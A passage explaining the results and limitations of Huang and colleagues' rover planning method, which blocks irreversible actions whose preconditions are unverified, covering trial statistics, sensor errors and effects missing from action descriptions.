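The first column covers 21,000 trials for each rule, including some in which every inventory entry was false and some in which the researchers corrupted every plan with an irreversible action. Mission times exclude the planner's computing time, a median of 744 seconds per run under Huang and colleagues' method.

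Under the rule without verification, 2,033 trials across the main set of tests contained a hazardous action, but only 12 of these resulted from a false record in the inventory. In 1,405 trials nobody had checked the false precondition, and in 616 a measurement had been inconclusive.

In the 58 detailed runs of Huang and colleagues' method, the planner proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The executor withheld all 23. The rule without verification allowed all 21 comparable actions in its own runs, and eight were hazardous. In six of these, the rover tried to put cargo on an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground. None of the 58 runs included a hazardous action, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5% per run, so the theorem and the larger set of trials provide stronger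 support for the method.

The researchers also tested the effect of sensor errors. No hazardous actions occurred in 5,000 trials with error rates of up to 2%. Hazardous actions occurred in 2 of 1,000 trials when 5% of readings were wrong, and in 4 of 1,000 when 10% were wrong. In the detailed simulation, 0.72% of readings were wrong on average, but the camera that checks whether the gripper is holding something was wrong in 3 of 64 cases. The quick trials also treated errors as independent, although a dirty lens could give the same wrong answer each time. Huang and colleagues leave such correlated errors to future work.

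### Effects missing from the rover's action descriptions

The theorem applies only if each action's description lists all of its effects. For example, the rover might check that a delivery stand is empty and then knock a container onto it while driving past. The description of driving lists only the change in the rover's position, so the record still shows the stand as empty. The executor then allows the rover to deliver cargo there, even though the stand is no longer empty, as the delivery's preconditions require. If the missing effect changed the state of a breaker, or anything else the rover reads before every action, the next reading would correct the record.

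An irreversible action can also do harm when all its preconditions are true. Suppose removing a module cuts the power to a heater that has to stay on. If the description does not list this effect, nobody has a reason to make the heater's state a precondition. The executor allows the removal, and the theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that the written preconditions are true.

The quick trials could not reveal either problem, because the simulated world followed the same rules as the action descriptions. Six missions did involve facts missing from the model. In one, a closed shutter made a power unit overheat, and the descriptions did not connect the shutter with the failure. The planner worked out the cause, and the rover completed all 18 standard runs of the six missions. But the omission in the shutter mission only kept a reversible action, resetting the unit, from having a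 lasting effect, and did not hide any permanent damage.

In the detailed simulation, some actions classed as reversible caused permanent failures. Picking up and putting down an object are classed as reversible because the rover can normally undo them. However, the rover dropped objects in 10 of 196 attempts to pick up or place one, and it cannot pick anything up from the ground. In five of the 58 runs, the planner gave up after an object came to rest out of reach. None of these drops counts as a hazardous action, because the definition covers only irreversible actions that start with a false precondition.
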